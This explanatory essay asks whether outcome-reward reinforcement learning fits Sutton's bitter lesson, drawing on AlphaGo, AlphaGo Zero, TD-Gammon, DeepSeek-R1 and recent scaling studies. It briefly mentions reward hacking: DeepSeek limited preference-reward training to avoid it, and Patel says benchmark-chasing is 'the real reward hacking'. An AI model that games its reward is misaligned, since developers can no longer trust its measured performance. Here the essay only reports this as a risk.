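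A label carries more information than a reward, although a label for an image classifier could be considered a kind of outcome, since the classifier makes only one decision. If the classifier picks the wrong category out of 1,000, a reward of zero rules out only that category, while a label gives the right one.

### AlphaGo: human games, then self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Its first policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

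A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself. It got a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. As with the algebra solution, every move shared the credit or blame for the result. The resulting network beat the one trained on human moves in more than 80% of their games.

AlphaGo also needed a value function to predict the winner from a position partway through a game. The team first tried to train one on complete human games, but it memorised the results. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a long game provides little more evidence than a short one. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team solved this by training on 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the reinforcement-trained policy had played against itself. Both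 errors were then about 0.23.

During a match, AlphaGo used search to combine these parts. A policy network trained to imitate people suggested which moves to examine, while quick simulated games and a value function trained on game outcomes judged the positions they led to. The imitation network suggested better moves for this purpose than the network trained on wins and losses, even though that network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value function, however, worked better when it learned from the stronger network's games than from the imitation network's.

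### AlphaGo Zero: a policy that imitates search

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and used no human games. A single neural network took in the board position and produced *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a prediction of the game's result between −1 and +1.

Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one started from the current position and followed a path down a tree of possible moves. It favoured moves that had led to good positions, that the network gave a high probability, and that earlier simulations had seldom tried. When it reached a position not yet in the tree, the network estimated that position's value, and the program averaged the estimate into the score of every move on the path. Over time, more of the simulations went through good moves. The share that went through each move from the current position determined its search probability,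 π. These search probabilities usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities did.

The program chose its move using π and carried on until the game ended with a result *z*, which was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. It then adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² trains the value function on the final result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.
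- −πᵀ log p trains the policy to imitate the search. It is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times minus the logarithm of the network's probability. Suppose the network gives three moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The penalty is about 1.19, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.64 if the network matched the search exactly.
- c‖θ‖² is a small charge for large network weights, θ, with *c* set at 0.0001. It discourages the network from memorising its training data and contains no information about Go.

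The policy term has the same form as the imitation objective for language models, except that π here denotes the teacher's policy. The teacher is the program's own search, which uses the same network with more computation. As the network improves, the search improves too and produces better moves for the network to imitate.

In AlphaGo Zero, the result *z* trains the value function, the value function guides the search, and the search trains the policy. The policy term itself does not include *z*. AlphaGo Zero is outcome-only reinforcement learning because winning or losing is its only reward, but its policy learns from detailed targets for every move, so "trained only on final results" is a misleading description.

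The result of a 200-move game carries at most one bit of information. The program attaches that result to all 200 positions, with the sign depending on whose turn it is, but the copies add no information. For each position, the search also produces a target distribution over 362 moves (the 361 points on the board and the option to pass), which gives 72,400 target probabilities for the whole game.

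Most of these 72,400 probabilities are tiny, and all of them come from the rules and the network's own estimates, so they are not independent facts about Go. But they indicate how the policy should change at each move, which a win or loss does not. The program needs 320,000 simulations to produce them for one such game, and this takes up much of its computation. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training.

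Search contributes just as much when AlphaGo Zero plays. The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185, but only 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without searching. A lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. The rating without search was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui.

### What the comparison with human games tested

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the network that had learned from three days of self-play. The player trained on human games was also stronger at first, but the self-play program defeated it within its first 24 hours of training.

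Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better than the self-play network at predicting the winners of professional games, but they list a lower error for the self-play network (0.177) than for the human-trained one (0.207).

Both networks in this experiment learned to imitate moves and predict final results, so it was not a contest between imitation and outcome rewards. They used the same loss, with a policy term and a value term, though the value term had a much smaller weight for the human-trained network. The main difference was that one network imitated people and the other imitated its own search, which kept getting better. The result shows the advantage of training targets that improve with computation. Because the people were amateurs, it does not establish how well a network could do by imitating only the best professionals.

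### Temporal-difference learning and rewards along the way

Sutton sees AlphaGo as a larger version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton developed, which trains a value function on the change between its successive predictions. The usual intuition is that a prediction made later in a game is better informed, so it can help correct an earlier one.

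Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights *w* after each move:

change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 … t

Yₜ is the predicted result at step *t*, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇Yₖ is the direction to change the weights to raise the prediction at step *k*. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. When λ is 0, the correction applies only to the latest prediction, and when λ is 1, it applies equally to all the earlier ones too. At the end of the game, the actual result *z* replaces the next prediction, so *z* is the only signal from outside the network.

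Suppose a player's predicted chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9, and then the game ends. The table compares the corrections to these predictions when λ is 0 with the corrections when every prediction is trained directly on the final result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Prediction | Win: next prediction as target | Win: final result as target | Loss: next prediction as target | Loss: final result as target |
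|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If the player threw away a winning position at the end, the temporal-difference method assigns the blame there and still gives credit for the earlier progress. Training on the final result lowers all three predictions, and only an average over many games shows which positions were good. But the temporal-difference method relies on predictions that are worthless at the start of training, and the result may take many games to affect predictions for the opening.

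When λ is 1, the two methods make the same correction if the weights barely change during a game. After a win, the corrections to a first prediction of 0.5 add up to (0.6 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, the same as if the final result of 1 had been the target. AlphaGo Zero's (z − v)² term gives the same kind of correction.

TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, always choosing the move with the best predicted result. After 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features, such as measures of important backgammon concepts. When Tesauro added those features to TD-Gammon, it greatly surpassed every earlier program. A later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon did not need human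 games, but human knowledge in its inputs still made it stronger, as Sutton would expect in the short term.

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton used this method to explain how an agent could pursue a ten-year goal such as building a successful company. In chess, taking an opponent's piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Progress with the company would likewise raise the predicted chance of success, and that increase "rewards the steps along the way".

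Sutton's own preferred method gives feedback at every step. This feedback comes from a value function that learns from results, rather than from a supervisor's advance approval. If the function overrates some kind of step, later results will tend to correct it.

Sutton also told Patel that AlphaGo waited for final outcomes while AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning. He is right about AlphaGo, but AlphaZero also learned from final outcomes. AlphaZero was DeepMind's more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and it learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues state in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that they trained its value function to predict the final outcome, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. They used the same loss function as for AlphaGo Zero, with the final outcome as the target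 rather than the next prediction, which temporal-difference learning would use.

His remark is true in the looser sense that AlphaZero's predictions about the future help train its policy. Its search uses estimates of later positions to decide which moves to prefer, and the policy learns from those preferences. But the published value function learns from completed games.

### What the four histories support

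In all four fields, computation took over work that hand-built knowledge had done, though at different speeds. Chess programs still used hand-made evaluation functions two decades after Deep Blue. AlphaZero did without one and beat Stockfish, a champion chess program that still relied on hand-made features, winning 155 of 1,000 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined only about 60,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 60 million. The extra computation had gone into training, where Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 16 to adjust the network.

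Outcome-only reward was not common to the winning methods, since three of the four fields did not use it. Speech and vision are especially strong counterexamples, because the scalable method that beat hand-built systems there was imitation of labelled examples. The histories support the broader claim that a learning system can use more computation if it has plenty of targets (labels, final results or the output of a search) and its designers do not have to write the answers into it.

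The best reply is that Go is the most relevant case, because only Go lets us compare versions with and without human examples, and removing the examples helped. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor because it learned from experience and did not use human knowledge. The computer scientist Satinder Singh drew a similar conclusion about AlphaGo Zero, writing in a comment included in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that reinforcement learning systems can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise.

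AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0, but AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. In a separate test on identical training data, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points and that combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the newer design and learned by the same self-play method after starting from human games.

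| Program | Started from human games | Hand-made features | Newer network design | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | no | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | no | yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Master, which started from human games as AlphaGo Lee did, accounts for 1,119 of those points. Zero was rated the remaining 327 points above Master and beat it 89–11 in a match. Master also used hand-made features and simulated games, which Zero did not, so the human games may not account for all of the 327 points.

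The reply therefore shows that human examples are not always worth keeping. In Go, a program that could generate its own games did better without human examples. But Master, which had started from human games, still beat the strongest human professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero also kept learning by imitation at every step, using moves from its own search instead of human moves.

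## How far does outcome-only reinforcement learning scale?

Outcome rewards have produced large and fairly predictable gains in language models on problems with checkable answers. In the best public measurements, the gains level off at a ceiling that depends on the model and the training set-up. The method needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, because a language model usually can't start from random attempts the way AlphaGo Zero did.

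### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

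Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. A program checked every answer by a fixed rule. It compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran submitted code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.
3. For each question, the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average, using the *DeepSeekMath* formula. The result is called the answer's advantage.
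4. The algorithm made every token of an answer more probable if the advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps.

R1-Zero is not strictly outcome-only, because it also uses a format reward. But that reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, and once all 16 answers use the right format, it adds the same amount to each and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average.

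Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every answer has the right format. The advantages then depend on how many of the 16 are correct:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a much stronger push than a routine one.

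Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised that to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although it received no specific reward for either. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), equal to 3.75% of the computation spent on the base model.

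R1-Zero was much weaker outside checkable problems. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, with added stages of imitation and with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
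| CodeForces rating | 1444 | 2029 |
| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Preferred answers to general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1's extra training stages made little difference on AIME, and R1-Zero did better on two of the other reasoning tests. R1 was far better at following instructions and handling general requests. DeepSeek used rewards for human preferences only in the last 400 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. To avoid the same problem on reasoning tasks, it used no learned reward model to score either outcomes or reasoning steps. DeepSeek describes scaling up pure reinforcement learning as an open challenge for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker.

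### Problems the model never solves

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, each answer's reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model's reasoning. Khatri and colleagues exclude these groups from their calculations, along with groups in which every answer is right.

If the model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This chance is 81% when *p* is 10%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, so it had 16 or 32 attempts at each. A developer can pay for more attempts, but needs about ten times as many to have the same chance of a success when *p* is ten times lower, and more attempts don't help if *p* is zero.

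Much therefore depends on what the base model learned by imitation. DeepSeek's researchers say that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

When ordinary text contains too few useful examples, developers add "mid-training", a further round of text prediction on material that resembles the reinforcement learning tasks. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that mid-training raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start and reduces how much the model still has to change. On this account, developers reach harder tasks partly by supplying more examples, so the gains are not due to outcome rewards alone.

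### Scaling curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how results improve with computation. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised mathematics problems and got a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection, and fitted this curve to its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct:

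R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely predicted the second. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 0.645, and B was 1.70. With that value of B, a model makes 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 76% with twice as much computation, 91% with four times as much and 98% with ten times as much, after which more computation on the same problems barely raises the pass rate.

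However, the ceiling depends on the recipe. In an early version of the set-up, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer answers also raised it, though both slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

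Khatri and colleagues link the bitter lesson to the finding that training recipes which look better with little compute can do worse with a lot. They compared methods that learn from final answers and left rewards for individual steps to future work, so their results don't show which kind of reward scales better. Their model had also been trained to imitate worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

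They also kept the model fixed and spent the extra computation on repeated passes over the same 52,000 or so problems. The plateau therefore doesn't rule out further gains from larger models and new problems. Outcome-only reinforcement learning would then count as a scalable method only if the human work required did not grow in proportion to the number of new problems.

In 2026, Dario Amodei told Patel that gains are log-linear across many tasks, which is compatible with this curve. The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight when computation is on a logarithmic axis, and a pass rate has to level off by 100%. Amodei also expects broader training to carry over to tasks that developers did not train on. He compares the present stage to the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned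 from a broad sample of the internet and generalised better. He says developers are now widening reinforcement learning in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

### At most one bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that outcome rewards provide very little information for their cost, in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In text prediction, a model finds out the right answer after every token. Ord estimates that this provides at most 16 bits per token early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is:

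H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information when the model's success rate is 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward therefore learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. For an AI agent that produces a million tokens on a long task, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that switching from text prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

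Comparing bits is evidently a poor way to predict how much a model will improve at one kind of task. Marking R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers as correct or incorrect provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, while the base model's training text contained about 44 trillion bits at Ord's figure of 3 bits per token. Yet the reinforcement learning multiplied the model's AIME score by five.

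Ord anticipates part of this, noting that his figures are upper limits, that a score for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He expects the main drawback to be a loss of breadth. Text prediction taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers choose to train. Amodei's hope for broad training conflicts directly with that prediction.

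Millidge, who at first agreed with Ord, now argues that the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about what the developer wants, while most of the bits from text prediction are noise for any one task. He points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. His explanation is plausible, but reinforcement learning may also work better because it makes failed attempts less probable, while imitating only the successes discards the information in the failures.

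He still agrees with Ord that the shortage of bits is real. He thinks reinforcement learning can move a strong model a short distance in a precise direction but can't teach a model language from nothing.

Millidge also restates the bitter lesson in statistical terms. More computation can average out random noise but can't remove a systematic error, so in the long run the best methods are noisy ones that are right on average. This is a better argument for outcome rewards than most appeals to history. A final result is a noisy guide to which steps helped, but over enough attempts the steps that help earn more reward on average. More attempts won't correct a judge who consistently misjudges some kind of step. But Millidge assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, and if it doesn't, the outcome reward has a systematic error too.

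### The price of further gains

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. For o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, while letting the finished model reason with 100 times as much computation raised it from about 20% to 80%. Because reinforcement learning raised accuracy about half as much for the same increase in computation, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much of it. The o3 chart fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

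These gains were cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as the base model, scaling it up tenfold adds only 9% of the base model's cost. Once the two cost the same, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, scaling reinforcement learning up tenfold multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over.

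The shortage of bits does not by itself explain the shallow slope. If every bit takes 10,000 times as much compute, the whole curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis but stays just as steep. The slope falls only if each bit takes more compute as training goes on, which can happen when attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are thin, since the o1 charts contain only a few points and OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis. Better algorithms can also make the curve much steeper. On comparable tests, Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as the type of algorithm DeepSeek used, though with far less computation than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was still a small expense.

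Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore a rough figure for two models from one company on one exam. A better algorithm could lower it, but each further improvement of the same size would still require multiplying the computation, as in Amodei's description.

Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Users pay for the extra tokens each time they run the model. Epoch AI expects this expense to be temporary, because it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

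### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the results, gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what the base model could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

A model can get better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256. Suppose training makes it much more reliable on problem A but stops it from ever solving problem B:

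| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version could.

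Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The result also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The trained models' answers were less varied than the base models', but raising their randomness to match did not close the gap.

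The training runs were modest, however. In the one Yue and colleagues followed most closely, the model trained on 2,000 problems. Its pass@1 on them rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer could eventually beat the base model.

ProRL, another 2025 study, supports the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. It used several techniques to keep the long run stable, including controls on how varied the model's answers were. Epoch AI likewise says that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they previously could not do, however much computation they used when answering. Its examples include many of the long software tasks used by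 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

Work from 2026 helps explain how a model can lose the ability to solve some problems while learning to solve others. At a 2% success rate, 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so training seldom reinforces correct answers to problem B, while training on easier problems keeps changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects such rarely solved problems. Most of its advantage over ordinary training came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could already solve. This evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks, but it suggests that some of the narrowing is avoidable.

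A fall in average pass@256 can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks a fixed set of problems that the base model failed to solve, and finds that an appreciable share became solvable during training. Chance could account for some of these. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail all 256 attempts, but it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256.

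A second experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by chance. It restricted training to problems of one difficulty, measured by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. A problem with no successes in eight attempts may still be solvable, since a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight about two-thirds of the time.

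Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, still favour the view that training only makes existing abilities more reliable. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which worked about equally well at every stage. But the experiment left little room for a new ability to appear, because the model could already solve almost all the problems within 256 attempts before training, and its accuracy improved by only 3.3 points.

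*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) largely reconciles the two views. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The model succeeds about once in 1.6 million attempts, so all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test will almost certainly fail. If training raises each step's success rate to 95%, the model solves the problem 13% of the time.

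The model could not have learned this from the 40-step problem, because it would almost never have earned a reward. But with a 70% chance of getting each step right, it solves a five-step problem 17% of the time, and about 95% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. Practice on short problems can therefore help the model solve long ones, even if it learns no new kind of step. Such practice does not help with a problem that needs a step the model never tries, because no attempt would earn a reward for taking that step.

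## How much human knowledge goes into an outcome reward?

Practice on short problems helps a model only if someone supplies the problems and a way to check the answers. An outcome reward lets the model decide how to solve a task, but people usually choose the tasks, build the setting in which the model attempts them, and define success. Outcome rewards are therefore not generally free of human knowledge. It is less clear whether this human work must grow with computation, because models have begun to do some of it.

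### What people supply

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting that determines their effects, such as a working copy of the rental site Airbnb. A task in that environment has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a verifier that scores the attempt. Someone has to think of the task, program the copy, fill it with realistic listings and make sure the verifier accepts the right answer.

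People also control how difficult the tasks are. Because training needs a mix of successes and failures, several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers may drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%, so they need harder tasks as the model improves. The initial success rate is above zero largely because the base model learned from human text.

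*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes the origin of SWE-rebench, a large set of coding environments. Its makers started with about 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept changes that the maintainers had accepted, that addressed a well-described problem and that came with tests. A model gets the software as it was before the change and has to fix the problem.

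| Part of the environment | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Software to be repaired | programmers on GitHub |
| Description of the problem | programmers on GitHub |
| Verifier, a set of tests that the repaired software must pass | the programmer who made the original repair |
| Evidence that the task is solvable | the original repair |
| Instructions for installing the software | a language model |
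| Rules for selecting tasks | the makers of SWE-rebench |
| Check that the tests fail before the original repair and pass after it | an automatic program |

Only 21,336 tasks, about one in 21, passed the selection. Machines did the repetitive work, but programmers wrote the problems, the verifiers and the solutions. They had done this for their own purposes, so SWE-rebench got the work for free, but buying chips can't produce more of it.

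In Sutton's defence, tests specify what working software does but not how to find a bug, much as the rules of Go specify what counts as a win but not how to achieve one. Writing tests is therefore different from building human ways of thinking into a system. But a method still doesn't scale if people have to write new tests for every increase in computation.

### Building in skills one environment at a time

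Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks AI companies are using reinforcement learning to do roughly what Sutton warned against. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a supply chain of companies whose environments teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

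Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that her lab would then need another training run for its next small task, and a different lab would need one for its own slides. A human employee is valuable because nobody has to set up separate training for every part of the job.

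Patel also quotes Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on experts' questions, answers and reasoning to "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems were programs in which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. The comparison is partly about imitation, because models copy the experts' reasoning as well as practising in environments the experts helped build.

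The training that companies buy is weaker evidence of poor generalisation than Patel suggests. A company may pay for Excel training because customers want the skill now, or because teaching it once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts the second reason for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

The work is expensive. Barber and Denain's sources mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. They report that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that these copies often cost about $20,000 each. Later in 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the leading labs' data budgets for the year to exceed $10 billion, though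 that covers more than environments. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, the firm also put the price of a high-quality software task above $10,000.

In August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that builds coding environments (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). Google has since completed the deal (IT之家, 2026, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购*). The deal was largely a way of hiring Mechanize's staff, so the price is a poor guide to what the environments are worth.

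Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computation. The task costs $200 to $2,000, which adds between 8% and 83% to that amount. Cheaper chips would lower the $2,400 but not the experts' fees, so human work would make up a growing share of the total. Sutton sees the same disadvantage in methods that rely on human knowledge.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the AI company SSI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that developers did not have to think hard about what data to use for text prediction, because they needed all of it. With reinforcement learning they have to choose, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want their next model to look good. If models also generalise poorly, that could explain why they do so well on tests but alternate between the same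 two bugs in ordinary use. Patel called the researchers' focus on tests "the real reward hacking".

If Sutskever is right, outcome rewards require more decisions from researchers than text prediction does, even though text prediction uses far more human writing. This is a problem for anyone who cites Sutton in favour of outcome rewards, because Sutton warned about researchers' own ideas. The difference is one of degree, since developers also make decisions when they filter training text.

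### Amodei's reply

Patel put his objection to Dario Amodei in *We are near the end of the exponential* in February 2026. Amodei answered that Anthropic aims to give the model enough variety in its environments to generalise, rather than to cover every skill. He compared this to training on text, where broad internet data gave GPT-2 enough variety and nobody tried to show a model every possible combination of words. He recalled giving a model from that period a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern. It was doing a rough version of linear regression (fitting a line to data), although it had never seen that exact exercise.

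There is some evidence for this kind of transfer. *ReSyn* (2026) trained models on varied, automatically generated reasoning environments and reported relative improvements of 14% and 27% on two broad reasoning benchmarks. Millidge told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He thought a lasting gap between environments and the real world was possible but unlikely. However, one seller of environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities.

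Even if Amodei's reply is right, outcome rewards still depend on human knowledge, because people decide what counts as enough variety. But if training in each environment also improves performance on tasks nobody has built an environment for, human work can grow more slowly than the model's abilities.

### If the engineers went on holiday

In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed asked who would generate synthetic data if all the engineers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. The same question applies to hand-built environments.

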